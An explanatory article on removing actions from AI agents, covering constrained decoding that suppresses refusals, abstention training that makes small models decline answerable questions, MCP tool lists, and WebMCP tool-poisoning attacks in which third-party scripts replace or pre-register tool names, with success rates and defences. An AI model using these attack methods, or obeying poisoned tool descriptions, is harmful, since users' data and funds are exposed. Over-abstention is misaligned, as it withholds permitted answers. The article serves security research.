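# Removing actions from an AI system: where it can happen and what it means for security

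## What it means to remove an action

An AI agent is a language model or other learned system that takes actions, such as searching, buying, writing files or moving a motor. Its action set is everything it can do at a given moment, including refusing, asking a question and stopping. Action removal means taking an option out of this set before the agent chooses. The controller is whoever can change the set, and may be the user, the developer who built the agent, the company that provides the model, a platform, a state or an attacker. In most research on attacks against learned agents, attackers alter what the agent observes, the rewards it learns from or how its actions turn out, and, as Kujur notes in *When Actions Disappear* (2026), leave its legal options intact.

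Suppose a travel-booking assistant's user holds a refundable ticket to Lisbon and wants to swap it for a cheaper one, at no more than €300. The assistant can search for flights, pay for one, cancel a booking, ask the user a question, or stop and report back (refusing is stopping with a reason). Searching, paying and cancelling are tools, which are functions outside the model that an agent can call. If the cheapest new fare is €340, the sensible course is to ask the user. If someone has removed the option to ask, the assistant can keep searching, overspend or give up, even though nobody has changed the model or its instructions or given it false information.

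Kujur states the idea formally for two-player games with hidden information, such as poker. The letter h stands for the situation in which the agent has to act. More exactly it is an information set: two states of the world that look the same to the agent share one h. A(h) is the set of legal actions in that situation. A mask M is a rule that assigns to every h the actions M(h) that remain available, subject to two conditions:

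M(h) ⊆ A(h) and |M(h)| ≥ 1

The first condition means the mask can remove actions but never add any, and the second guarantees that at least one is left. An action has been removed at h whenever M(h) has fewer members than A(h). For the assistant, A(h) = {search, pay, cancel, ask, stop}, and removing ask gives M(h) = {search, pay, cancel, stop}. A mask that left only {pay} would make paying a forced move. Because M depends on h, a controller can allow asking throughout the search and remove it only once the price passes the limit. Kujur also gives the adversary a budget k, the largest number of situations in which it may remove anything, so an adversary with a small budget has to choose those situations carefully.

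Two features of the definition need adjusting outside games. First, the rules of poker fix A(h), but a deployed agent has no rulebook, so A(h) has to mean what the agent could do if the controller left it alone. A cancel function that the developer never built is therefore absent from A(h) rather than removed. Second, the definition always leaves at least one action because a poker player must act on their turn. It does not cover an agent that someone has switched off, which has no action set.

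### Four layers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which programs called servers offer tools to AI applications. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), and by July 2026 its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host is the application that runs the model and passes its tool calls to servers, such as Claude Code or Claude Desktop (Model Context Protocol documentation). Inside the host, a separate client handles the traffic with each server. Under the protocol's *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the host controls which connections exist and enforces security policy and consent, while a server receives only the context it needs and cannot read the whole conversation.

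An action can be removed at four places in an AI system. The closest to the model is its output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format. If the format allows only "pay" or "cancel", the model cannot write a question, no matter how likely a question was before the block. The developer who writes the format and the provider whose software enforces it usually control this layer.

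Telling a model which actions it may take is weaker than blocking the others. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play chess with the permitted moves listed in the prompt. The models could still name a move that was not on the list, in which case a checking program ended the attempt and imposed a fixed penalty. In their formal account, a finite penalty only discourages a forbidden move. It becomes equivalent to a hard mask, which rules the move out entirely, only in the limit as the penalty grows without bound.

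Actions can also be removed from the list of tools. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an MCP client fetches this list from each server and puts the names and descriptions in the system prompt, the standing text that accompanies every request. A model has little reason to call a tool that is missing from that text. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list to be empty, to change over time and to differ with the caller's authorisation. The server's operator therefore has most of the control over the list, and the host has the rest because it decides which tools to pass on. As routine housekeeping, a client using one common connection method must drop any tool whose definition breaks certain formatting rules, and the only record the standard recommends is a warning in a log.

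Permissions can block a tool that is on the list. The payment tool may need the user's credentials, and the host may ask the user to confirm each purchase. The standard recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. Users, their employers' administrators and the makers of the host usually control permissions. Permissions overlap with the tool list because a server may return only the tools the caller is permitted to use, in which case removing a permission also removes the tool from the list.

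The last layer is the services and surroundings on which the agent acts, such as the airline's booking system, the payment network, the internet connection or, for a robot, its motors. The companies that run the services control this layer, and governments can regulate it. Kujur's examples of how actions disappear in practice are hardware failures, changes in regulation, the retirement of programming interfaces, and sandboxing, which means running an agent in a closed-off environment. Most of these belong to this layer.

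An action is available only if every layer allows it. Whoever controls one layer can therefore remove the action alone, but a user who wants it back may need several controllers to cooperate.

### What removal is not

Action perturbation leaves every option open and changes the action that the agent has already chosen. The assistant orders the Tuesday flight and the order goes through for Thursday. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions. In one, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s, and π̄(a|s) is the adversary's, then the executed action follows the mixture

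(1 − α) π(a|s) + α π̄(a|s).

The other version suits continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, and the system carries out a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action ā, (1 − α)a + αā. In both versions, the adversary has no influence when α = 0. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), too, the agent decides first and an adversary then adds a disturbance of limited size. Removal differs from these perturbations because it happens before the agent decides.

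False information can lead an agent to choose badly, but it doesn't change which actions the agent can take or how they are executed. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) gives a formal version, in which the agent observes an altered state ν(s) while the world moves on from the true state s. Attacks on tool-using agents often have this form. The attacker in *Evo-Attacker* (2026) intercepts what an agent's tools return and rewrites a limited number of the replies. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), the attacker rewrites only a tool's description. In one example, an altered description of an account-backup tool leads the agent to add an email step to its plan, even though the tool works as it did before.

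An attacker can also add options. *MalTool* (2026) studies tools that a user installs for their advertised function and that do harm once an agent calls them. Such a tool lies outside A(h), so adding it does not by itself remove an action. But adding enough tools can remove actions. When a catalogue holds too many tools for a model to read, a search component passes on only the k closest matches to the request, so an attacker who fills all k places hides every other tool. In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) did this for up to 95% of requests on a large test catalogue by adding tools equal to about 1% of it. The agent could still answer in plain text, but it could no longer see its original tools.

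### Hard cases

If the cancel tool stays on the list but always returns an error, the assistant can still call it, but nothing the assistant does can cancel a ticket. Whether this removes an action depends on whether actions are defined as calls or as results. Defining them as results is better for security, since the user cares about the ticket. By that definition, cancelling has been removed even though the tool list is unchanged.

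The same case resembles perturbation. In Kujur's experiments, the perturbing adversary could replace the agent's chosen action with another legal one or with nothing, and a tool that always fails also turns a choice into nothing. The difference is timing. If every cancellation was bound to fail, the option was gone before the assistant chose. If an attacker inspects each call as it arrives and blocks some of them, cancelling was still possible when the assistant chose, and perturbation describes the event better.

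Suppose the cancel tool works, but the agent receives a message that it doesn't. Zhang, Li and colleagues test a similar attack, in which an attacker's tool replies "This tool is no longer available" and directs the agent to a replacement that carries out the real attack. If the same message were about the airline's working tool, it would be false, because M(h) still contains cancelling. An agent that believes the message may behave exactly as if the tool were gone. A test call would correct that belief, but it wouldn't restore a tool that had really been removed.

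A user who revokes the assistant's permission to pay has removed an action in the full sense, and has every right to. A single "no" at a confirmation prompt is less clear-cut, because the assistant has already chosen to pay and the user blocks only that purchase. This resembles a perturbation that replaces the chosen action with nothing. If the host then refuses all further purchases, paying is no longer an available action from the next situation onwards.

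When a robot arm seizes up, the actions that need it are gone even though nobody chose to remove them. Engineers have long studied such failures under the name of fault-tolerant control, which Kujur treats as the accidental counterpart of adversarial removal. A fault counts as removal only if it is complete. If the arm still moves, but too weakly or slightly off course, the fault is a perturbation. Tessler and colleagues had disturbances of this kind in mind, such as a sudden push or a robot heavier than the one in training.

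### Three questions for any setting

The hard cases depend on who has control, whether the agent can see the removal, and which options are left. These questions apply in every setting where options disappear.

Who has control affects what a user can do about a removal. Motive matters less than one might expect, because the notation does not include it. The assistant is left with {search, pay, ask, stop} and cannot cancel the ticket whether the airline retires its old interface, a government orders the airline to stop serving certain customers, or an attacker blocks its address. Security engineers also remove actions deliberately under the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. Hostility does affect the situations in which an action is removed. An adversary can wait until the loss would do harm, whereas an outage happens regardless of whether anyone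 needs to cancel. In Kujur's game experiments, chosen removals did far more damage than random ones.

Whether the agent can see a removal varies. The chess models of Zhang, Wang and colleagues could read their current options in the prompt, while Kujur's victim receives only M(h), with no sign that A(h) was larger. MCP falls between these cases. A server that supports change notices should send one when its tool list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. A client may also keep a copy of the list for a period the server states, which is five minutes in the standard's example. The model may therefore still see a tool after the server has removed it. Calling that tool produces an "unknown tool" error, which the host may pass on to the model. By contrast, the host should pass on the error when a tool runs and fails, so the model may get less information about a missing tool than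 about one that failed.

The harm from removing an action depends on which actions remain. Granados describes a model without any tools, which falls back on listing steps for the user to carry out by hand. This is tedious but mostly harmless. The result is similar when the agent keeps an escalation option, an action that reports it is blocked and hands the task to a person. An assistant left with only {search, pay} cannot escalate. Removing "ask" and "stop" can therefore do more harm than removing "pay", even though paying is the action that looks dangerous.

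### Availability, and what happens when a check fails

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality keeps information from unauthorised people, and integrity protects it from unauthorised change or destruction. US law, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology (2017), defines availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Removing an action is a loss of availability because the system can no longer use that action. This loss can cause further harm. If the assistant cannot ask the user and pays €340 anyway, the user loses money in a transaction they never approved.

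Safety checks bring the properties into conflict. Suppose a fraud check that must approve every payment cannot run. A fail-open system makes the payment anyway, while a fail-closed system refuses. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* lists failing open as a weakness, in which a design responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state when a more secure one was available. The US firewall requirement in STIG Viewer's *SRG NET 000365 FW 000239* (2014) follows the fail-closed approach. A firewall that fails must either keep enforcing its rules or stop passing all traffic, and if it stops traffic, the network needs another way to stay available. If the travel assistant fails closed, anyone who can disable the fraud check can also stop it from making payments, but if it fails open, the same person can get payments through unchecked.

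## Answer formats that leave no way to refuse

A language model refuses by writing something, such as "I can't help with that" or "cannot tell". A strict answer format can remove such responses from the action set, so that the model can't decline a harmful request or say that the input doesn't contain the answer.

### How constrained decoding works

Before it writes each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability of writing that token is

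p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In constrained decoding, the developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields in the answer and the values each may take. The provider's software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which tokens could come next in a valid answer. At each step, the software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. Since e^(−∞) is zero, those tokens have no chance of appearing, and the software samples from the rest. It then applies the grammar again for the next token.

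Suppose a company uses a model to process refund requests, and its form accepts only "approve" or "deny". One customer has attached no receipt, and the model's scores favour "cannot tell". The software blocks that answer at its first token, "cannot". If no other token has a meaningful chance, the numbers might be:

| Next token | Score | Probability before | Score after masking | Probability after |
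|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot | 2.0 | 80% | −∞ | 0% |
| approve | 0.1 | 12% | 0.1 | 60% |
| deny | −0.3 | 8% | −0.3 | 40% |

The software divides each of the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 20%, which raises the chance of approving the refund from 12% to 60%. If the software always takes the most likely token, the model approves every such request. The completed form looks the same as one the model had no doubt about.

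A free-text field for reasons would let the model object, but the decision field would still contain "approve" or "deny". OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* states that the model fills in the fields in the order of the schema, so if the decision comes first, the model can only explain a choice it has already made.

### When the format is only a request

A developer can instead ask for the format in the prompt, for example by telling the model to reply only "approve" or "deny". The model can still write "cannot tell", but the request changes the scores and can make refusal much rarer.

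*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, one of which is correct. The researchers tested two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, without letting either reason before answering.

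The models received every question in two forms. The multiple-choice form showed the four options and told the model to output only the letter of the correct one. The open-ended form left out the options, and for 830 questions the researchers also had to change the wording, for example from "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

The researchers ran each open-ended question ten times on Llama and eight times on Qwen, and counted replies with phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. For multiple choice, they took the most likely first token from the model's whole vocabulary and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. No software blocked any token, so the models could refuse in either format.

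Llama refused in 3,713 of 36,680 open-ended runs (about 10%), and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (about 1.3%). In multiple-choice form, both models almost never refused, even on the questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open-ended runs. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it had never refused.

The two ways of counting differ. Taking only the most likely token would hide a refusal that had, say, a 30% chance, but the token probabilities suggest that this did not happen. Almost all of Llama's refusals began with "I", compared with fewer than 2% of its other answers. When questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form were asked as multiple-choice questions, the probability that its answer would start with "I" ranged from just under 1% to about 5%, depending on the experiment.

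### What happens inside the model

A model passes its input through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 in Qwen3-8B, and produces its scores after the last one. Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which estimates from an earlier layer what the model is about to write. When questions were in multiple-choice form, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The rise looked the same whether or not the model refused the open-ended version.

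Refusal developed more slowly. When questions were open-ended, the probability of a refusal's first word rose from about layer 11 to layer 25 in Llama, and from layer 16 to layer 35 in Qwen. It rose higher for questions that the model usually refused. With multiple-choice questions, it stayed near zero at every layer.

The researchers also compared the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They averaged the activations for prompts that a model refused, did the same for prompts that it answered, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that refusal depends on a single direction of this kind. Cosine similarity measures how closely an activation points along the direction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

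On questions that Llama mostly refused, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03, so in this respect Llama processed the hazardous multiple-choice questions much like harmless ones. The evidence from Qwen is weaker because its values showed the same pattern but were close to zero, and it had refused very few questions to begin with.

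These measurements show that refusal doesn't develop when the model settles on a letter, but they don't show that choosing the letter is the cause. To test this, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads that most strongly raised the scores of A, B, C and D, replacing their output with zeros or with an average value. Attention heads are the components of a layer that carry information from one part of the text to another.

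In Llama, disabling the selected heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 77% to about 64% and raised the probability of starting with "I" from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers changed little. The selected heads therefore contribute to the effect, but disabling them restored only a small part of the missing refusals. Some of the increase for "I" may also have occurred simply because any fall in one token's probability has to raise the probability of others.

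The test failed in Qwen, where refusal did not return. It also failed in Llama when the system prompt told the model to answer only with a letter, as in the main comparison. The causal evidence therefore covers only Llama, and only under some prompts.

A simpler experiment with a clearer result varied the text around 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. When the prompt showed the options and said that exactly one was correct, the probability of a refusal was between 34% and 52%. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it from about 50% to about 5%. Three different wordings gave similar results, and it made no difference whether the instruction came from the system prompt or the user. Most of the drop therefore comes from the letter-only instruction, which evaluators add to make answers easy to score, rather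 than from the options.

### What multiple-choice safety tests measure

A WMDP score measures whether a model can pick out hazardous facts. The lack of refusals helps here, because a model that refused would look ignorant. But the score is weak evidence of whether the model would give the same facts to someone who asked for them. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting multiple-choice scores together with open-ended results. They note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI draw partly on benchmarks, so the difference between the two kinds of results could affect decisions to release a model.

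Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points on benchmarks covering subjects such as social bias and truthfulness. Góral and colleagues gave models questions whose options were all wrong. Models trained to follow human preferences tended to choose one anyway, while models without that training were more likely to decline.

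The WMDP results come from two small models and one benchmark. The size of the effect in leading models is uncertain, because they are far larger and often reason before they answer, which may give them more opportunity to refuse. However, researchers have shown that attackers can defeat these models' refusals by writing the output format themselves.

### Adding an option to abstain

Adding an answer such as "cannot tell" to the format helps only if the model chooses it at the right times. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, added "Cannot be determined" to multiple-choice questions that all had a correct answer, and some small models chose it most of the time.

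SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, chose it on 93% of the questions in ARC-Challenge (science), 87% in MMLU (many academic subjects) and 52% in CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). OLMo-2-1B, with about a billion parameters, chose it on 59%, 43% and 22%, respectively. Three models with between 1.7 and 3.8 billion parameters never chose it on more than 13% of the questions before Rath trained them further.

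Choosing the option is more reasonable than it seems if the model would otherwise have guessed. When the option was added to ARC-Challenge, SmolLM2-360M chose it on 93% of questions, but its accuracy fell by only 23 percentage points, so most of the answers it gave up would have been wrong.

More seriously, training a model to decline can make it decline questions it could otherwise answer. Rath added examples of declining to the training data of SmolLM2-1.7B. The examples came from BBQ, a benchmark about social bias in which "unknown" is the right answer when a text gives no basis for choosing between two people. When these examples made up 7% of the data, the model still answered 75% of the science questions in ARC-Easy correctly if it had no option to abstain. When it had that option, it abstained on 95% of them, and its accuracy fell to 4%. Even when the examples made up 1% of the data,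 the model abstained on 63% of questions, compared with 14% before the training.

Rath also paired unanswerable examples with answerable versions of the same question, but this did not teach the model when to decline. Using far fewer unanswerable examples (0.1% to 0.5%) avoided the collapse but somewhat reduced the model's accuracy on answerable questions.

The models that abstained on almost every question still did better on common bias measures, because abstaining avoids picking the stereotyped person. To test whether a model can decline sensibly, an evaluator therefore needs both questions that have an answer and questions that don't. Rath's models are all small, and each of these tests used a single run, so the rates may not carry over to larger systems.

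Large models can make the opposite mistake of declining too rarely. Rath cites a study by Matheson and colleagues in which large hosted models filled in clinical registries from medical records. The models could choose one of the permitted values or decline. They declined on only 1% of several thousand observations, and they seldom declined on the questions where they were least accurate.

### How providers handle refusals

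Constrained decoding on its own would make a refusal impossible unless the schema allowed one. Anthropic and OpenAI both let their models bypass the schema for safety refusals. According to Anthropic's guide *Structured outputs*, a refusal by Claude takes precedence over the schema, so the reply carries the stop reason "refusal" and may not match the format. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field so that a developer's program can detect it and show it to the user.

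The program has to look for these signals. Anthropic warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a system that monitors only the error rate will miss it. The response also names the policy category behind the refusal. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* says the company's Python and Node software kits read refusals automatically.

Neither mechanism helps with the missing receipt, because nothing about that request is unsafe. OpenAI warns that a model always tries to fit the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. The company suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases, but this works only if the schema allows them. On a form that accepts only "approve" and "deny", the decoder would block the sentence.

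The developer can solve this by adding "cannot tell" to the permitted values. OpenAI requires the model to fill in every field, but a developer can allow "null", meaning empty, as a value. Anthropic's schemas also support null. Anthropic doesn't apply the grammar to the model's reasoning, so a model that reasons before it answers may detect that the receipt is missing. But the model can't report this in its answer unless the format offers a suitable value.

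Anthropic's software also adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, so the model is asked to use the format as well as constrained to it. This request may make a refusal less likely before the grammar blocks anything, although the WMDP experiments did not test this feature.

### Forced tool calls

A developer can stop a model from replying only in plain text by requiring it to call a tool. Anthropic's interface controls this with a setting called "tool choice". The "auto" option lets the model decide whether to call a tool, "any" requires it to call one of the available tools, and "tool" requires it to call a particular one. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the software enforces "any" and "tool" by writing the start of the reply itself. The model then can't explain itself or ask a question before the call, even if prompted to.

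Several of Anthropic's current models no longer accept forced tool calls. *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a tutorial that Anthropic has since updated, notes that Claude Haiku 5.5 allows them, while Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 return an error. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists the error as a change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and Anthropic kept it in Fable 5.2. Developers can instead name the tool in the prompt, which leaves the model free to answer in text.

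Forcing a model to call one tool doesn't remove its other tools. In one of Albert's examples, the developer forces Haiku 5.5 to call a tool that rates the mood of a message. The writer of the message had four cats, has just adopted two more and wants the reader to guess the total. The model calls the required tool and then a calculator.

In another example, a customer-service assistant must always call a tool, but it can still ask questions because one of its two tools sends the customer a text message. When a customer asked about an order without giving a username, the assistant used that tool to ask for it. If the developer had supplied only the other tool, which looks up customers by username, the assistant would have had no way to ask and might have invented a username. The messaging tool gives the assistant an alternative to guessing, as an escalation option does for an agent that is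 stuck.

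## Tool lists that someone else can change

Anthropic's customer-service assistant could ask for a username only because its tool list included a messaging tool. An agent's host, not the agent, assembles this list from entries that other people supply, and several of those people can delete an entry or replace it with something else under the same name.

### How an agent gets its list

The host's clients fetch a list of tools from each server, and the model reads the tools' names and descriptions. Each entry also has a schema for the tool's inputs and may include annotations, such as a hint that the tool only reads data. A long list arrives in pages, and the client has to request each one.

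When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and the inputs. This means only the name connects the description the model read to the function that runs.

Since July 2026, a server can no longer give each connection a different list of tools, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. Under the current rules, the list also must not change as a side effect of the client's other requests. An airline that follows the standard can't respond to one assistant's refund lookup by withdrawing its cancel tool from that assistant, but it can still withdraw the tool from everyone.

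A client can learn of a change by fetching the list again when its copy expires or by subscribing to change notices. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server replies to a subscription by stating which kinds of notice it will send. A notice shows that the list has changed but not how, so the client must fetch the new list. If a connection to a server on the same computer breaks, the client must subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of the old subscription.

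Applications handle these notices differently. The protocol's Python software development kit discards its stored tool list as soon as a notice arrives, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation. The code editor Zed reloads its tools automatically, as Sørnes and Zubiaga describe in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*. Users of Cursor, another code editor, complained in the forum thread *MCP* that the editor ignored notices during a session. One pointed out that a server may offer only a login tool until the user logs in, then add the rest. An editor that ignores the notice never gives the model those other tools.

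### Where an entry can disappear

Suppose the travel assistant gets its cancel tool from an airline's MCP server. If a registry, a catalogue where users find servers, stops listing that server, new users are unlikely to connect to it. Hosts that already have the server's address can usually keep using it.

The airline can delete the entry for everyone. An administrator can delete it for one employee by narrowing the employee's authorisation.

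A company may also send its agents' traffic through a gateway, a program that filters requests. Requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, which gateways can use to decide whether to allow a call, according to the Model Context Protocol's release post. If the administrator blocks "cancel" at the gateway, the tool remains on the list but every call to it fails.

Stored copies of a tool list are another weak point. A server can mark its list as public, which lets intermediaries keep one copy and serve it to many clients. If that copy is out of date, it can leave all of those clients without a new tool.

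An entry can also disappear by accident. Tool names need to be unique only within a server, so two servers may both offer a tool called "search". A client that stores tools by name alone could overwrite one with the other. Model Context Protocol recommends adding a server identifier to each name, but advises against using the server's self-reported name, because two servers can have the same one.

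### Tools on a web page

WebMCP is a protocol that lets a web page offer tools directly to an AI agent. An airline could use it to offer a "cancel" tool on its own site without running an MCP server. WebMCP is a proposed standard, and websites can join a public trial from Chrome 149 (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

The page's code registers each tool with the browser, which keeps a table of names and definitions. *WebMCP*, a draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, requires an error if the page tries to register a tool under a name already in the table. To remove a tool later, the page triggers a signal that it attached when registering the tool.

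Chrome 148 removed an older command for deleting tools. Now only code that can trigger a tool's original signal can delete that tool, as kashishhora (2026) notes in *Support AbortSignal-based tool unregistration (Chrome 148)*. A page can also have the browser notify it when the list changes, according to Klepper and Beaufort (2026) in *Imperative API*.

Browsers separate websites by origin, which is roughly the site's address, such as https://example.com. By default, Chrome doesn't let an embedded page from another origin register tools, and it hides a page's tools from other sites. These rules don't stop third-party scripts, because the browser treats a script as part of the page that loads it. When the airline's page loads an advertising script from another company, that script runs with the airline's origin.

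Chrome for Developers' (2026) security advice for site builders covers access from other origins but not scripts on the same page. In April 2026, the draft specification's security considerations section was empty. The project's open issues include the risk of third-party scripts overwriting registered tools, according to Valence Security's *what is webmcp security*.

### Replacing a tool under its own name

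*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests what an attacker could do with a compromised third-party script, such as an advertising component that a website loads from elsewhere. The attacker uses the script to change the site's tools, aiming to make the agent call a malicious tool and hand over data from its task.

The researchers used four tasks, each of which required three tools in a fixed order:

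- finding an article on AI safety and saving it to a knowledge base
- summarising weekly sales and emailing the report to managers
- applying a discount code and checking out a shopping cart
- checking the version of a graphics driver and installing the latest one

The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker. In this setup, the tool sent the data as soon as the agent called it.

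Two of the attacks took over the name of a legitimate tool. In one, the script deleted the tool and registered a malicious one under the same name. In the other, the script registered the name first, so the site's own tool never reached the list. Both are removals, because the agent would have had the legitimate tool if the script had not changed the list.

Two more attacks added a malicious tool described as a required step, for example by saying it must be called before sending any email. A fifth attack used the same kind of description and also took over a tool name.

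| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the tool and replace it | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Register the name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Add a tool with a misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Hide the instruction in a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
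| Combine both methods | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

The percentages are consistent with 40 runs per model for each attack, the number the paper gives for Claude and the long description.

Taking over a tool's name works because the model already has a reason to call that tool. When Lee and colleagues added a malicious tool with a neutral name and description and left the legitimate tools in place, no model called it. Better models may not help much against a replacement, since nothing in the list has to look suspicious. Both name attacks succeeded in every run against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older models, and almost as often against the newer models.

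Results for added tools depended heavily on the details. In one experiment, agents called a malicious tool in 87% of runs when the only change was to mark it as read-only. In another, a tool with the same mark but a different name and description succeeded in 6% of runs.

Agents rarely completed their tasks after a name attack because the malicious tool usually stopped them at the first step. The researchers attribute this to how they built the tool. A real attacker could make the tool return a believable result so that the agent carried on, which means defenders can't rely on failed tasks to reveal an attack.

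The experiments used a JavaScript substitute for WebMCP rather than Chrome's own version, and the agent ran outside the browser. The attacks may work less well, or differently, in a real browser.

### When the replacement has to happen

The researchers repeated the delete-and-replace attack at four points. It succeeded in every run when the script replaced the tool before the agent started. It never succeeded when the script replaced the tool later: after the agent had fetched its list but before the model chose a tool, after the model had chosen but before the client sent the call, or after the first call.

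Lee and colleagues conclude that the replacement has to happen before the agent first calls the tool. But two of the three failed attempts in their results also came before that call, which suggests an earlier deadline. The results fit better if the deadline is when the agent fetches its tool list.

This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which the script replaced the tool during the task, after a trigger and before the first call, and succeeded in 94% of runs. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from replacing the tool before the agent started. But a replacement made after the start and before the first call seems to fall in the period when no replacements succeeded in the timing test.

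The trigger may have come before the agent fetched its list, or the agent may have fetched the list again after the change, but the paper doesn't say. The 94% result is good evidence that agents will use a malicious replacement if it is on the list they read, but weak evidence that an attacker can switch tools during a task. The 100% result for registering first doesn't have this problem, because that attack took place before the session began.

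### Removal without replacement

If a script only deletes the airline's cancel tool, the travel assistant can't use it to cancel the ticket, which is a denial of service. The user still has the ticket and can phone the airline. If the script also registers its own cancel tool, the assistant may send the booking details to the attacker and report that it has cancelled the ticket.

Kujur's mask describes only the first case, because replacement also adds an action outside A(h). Replacement harms confidentiality as well as availability, and it also harms integrity if the false tool changes anything.

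Replacing a tool is also harder to detect than deleting one, because the list can keep the same length and the same names. The user may also lose a confirmation prompt. Chrome lets a site mark a tool as consequential so that the browser or agent can ask the user before running it, but a replacement comes with its own annotations and can omit the mark.

An agent that can operate the web page may be able to work around a deletion by clicking the airline's ordinary cancel button, though Chrome for Developers describes this as less reliable than calling a tool. A malicious script could also tamper with the button. Other agents may respond to the deletion by inventing a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

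The WebMCP study doesn't show how often agents would do any of these things. All ten of its attacks involve a malicious tool, so none tests removal alone. The failed replacements in the timing test might have provided some evidence, but the paper reports only whether those attacks succeeded, not whether the agents finished their tasks. Kujur measured removal alone, but in games rather than with tool lists.

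### Deleted packages and reused names

Software developers have dealt with both problems before. In March 2016, the programmer Azer Koçulu deleted more than 250 of his packages from npm, the main registry of JavaScript code. He was protesting npm's decision to give the name of one of them, kik, to the messaging company Kik. He also deleted left-pad, an 11-line function that adds characters to the start of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, often through other packages, and their developers could no longer build them.

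Within minutes, another programmer, Cameron Westland, published an identical function under the abandoned name. npm allowed this as long as he used a new version number. Many builds still failed because they required version 0.0.3 exactly, and npm restored the original about two and a half hours after the failures began.

Westland was trying to help, but someone hostile could have claimed the name just as easily. Projects that accepted the latest version would then have run the attacker's code. Those that required version 0.0.3 stayed broken for longer but were protected from a substitute. npm later made it much harder for authors to delete packages that others relied on.

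AI models have had a similar problem. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, identifies each model by its author's account name and the model's name. In 2025, Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, showed that when an author deleted an account, someone else could register the account name and upload a different model at the old address. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed some models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered those authors' account names, uploaded models containing their own code and gained access to the cloud environments that ran them.

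Anyone who uses such a model can guard against this by requesting a specific revision or keeping a copy. A copy also protects against deletion. Tools on a remote server are harder to protect, because a host can copy the tool's description but not the service behind it.

### Binding a tool to its source

Lee and colleagues recommend giving each tool a permanent identifier tied to its origin, the page or frame it belongs to, and the script that registered it. The agent would check this identifier rather than trust the tool's name.

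A simpler version recorded each tool's origin and rejected any later registration under the same name from a different origin. In tests, it reduced the success rate of both name attacks to 0%. A second defence restricted the data that third-party tools could receive, and it reduced the success rate of the other three attacks to 0%. Agents still called the target tool in most of these attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

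These results may not hold in a browser. The researchers simulated the origin check in the program that connected the agent to the page. In a real browser, a third-party script shares the page's origin, so checking the origin alone wouldn't distinguish the attacker's tool from the site's. The full recommendation is to also record which script registered the tool, which avoids this problem, but the researchers didn't test that part.

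When two tools share a name, a rule that rejects the later one would reject the site's own tool if the attacker registered first. The check must therefore be configured in advance with the source that is entitled to the name.

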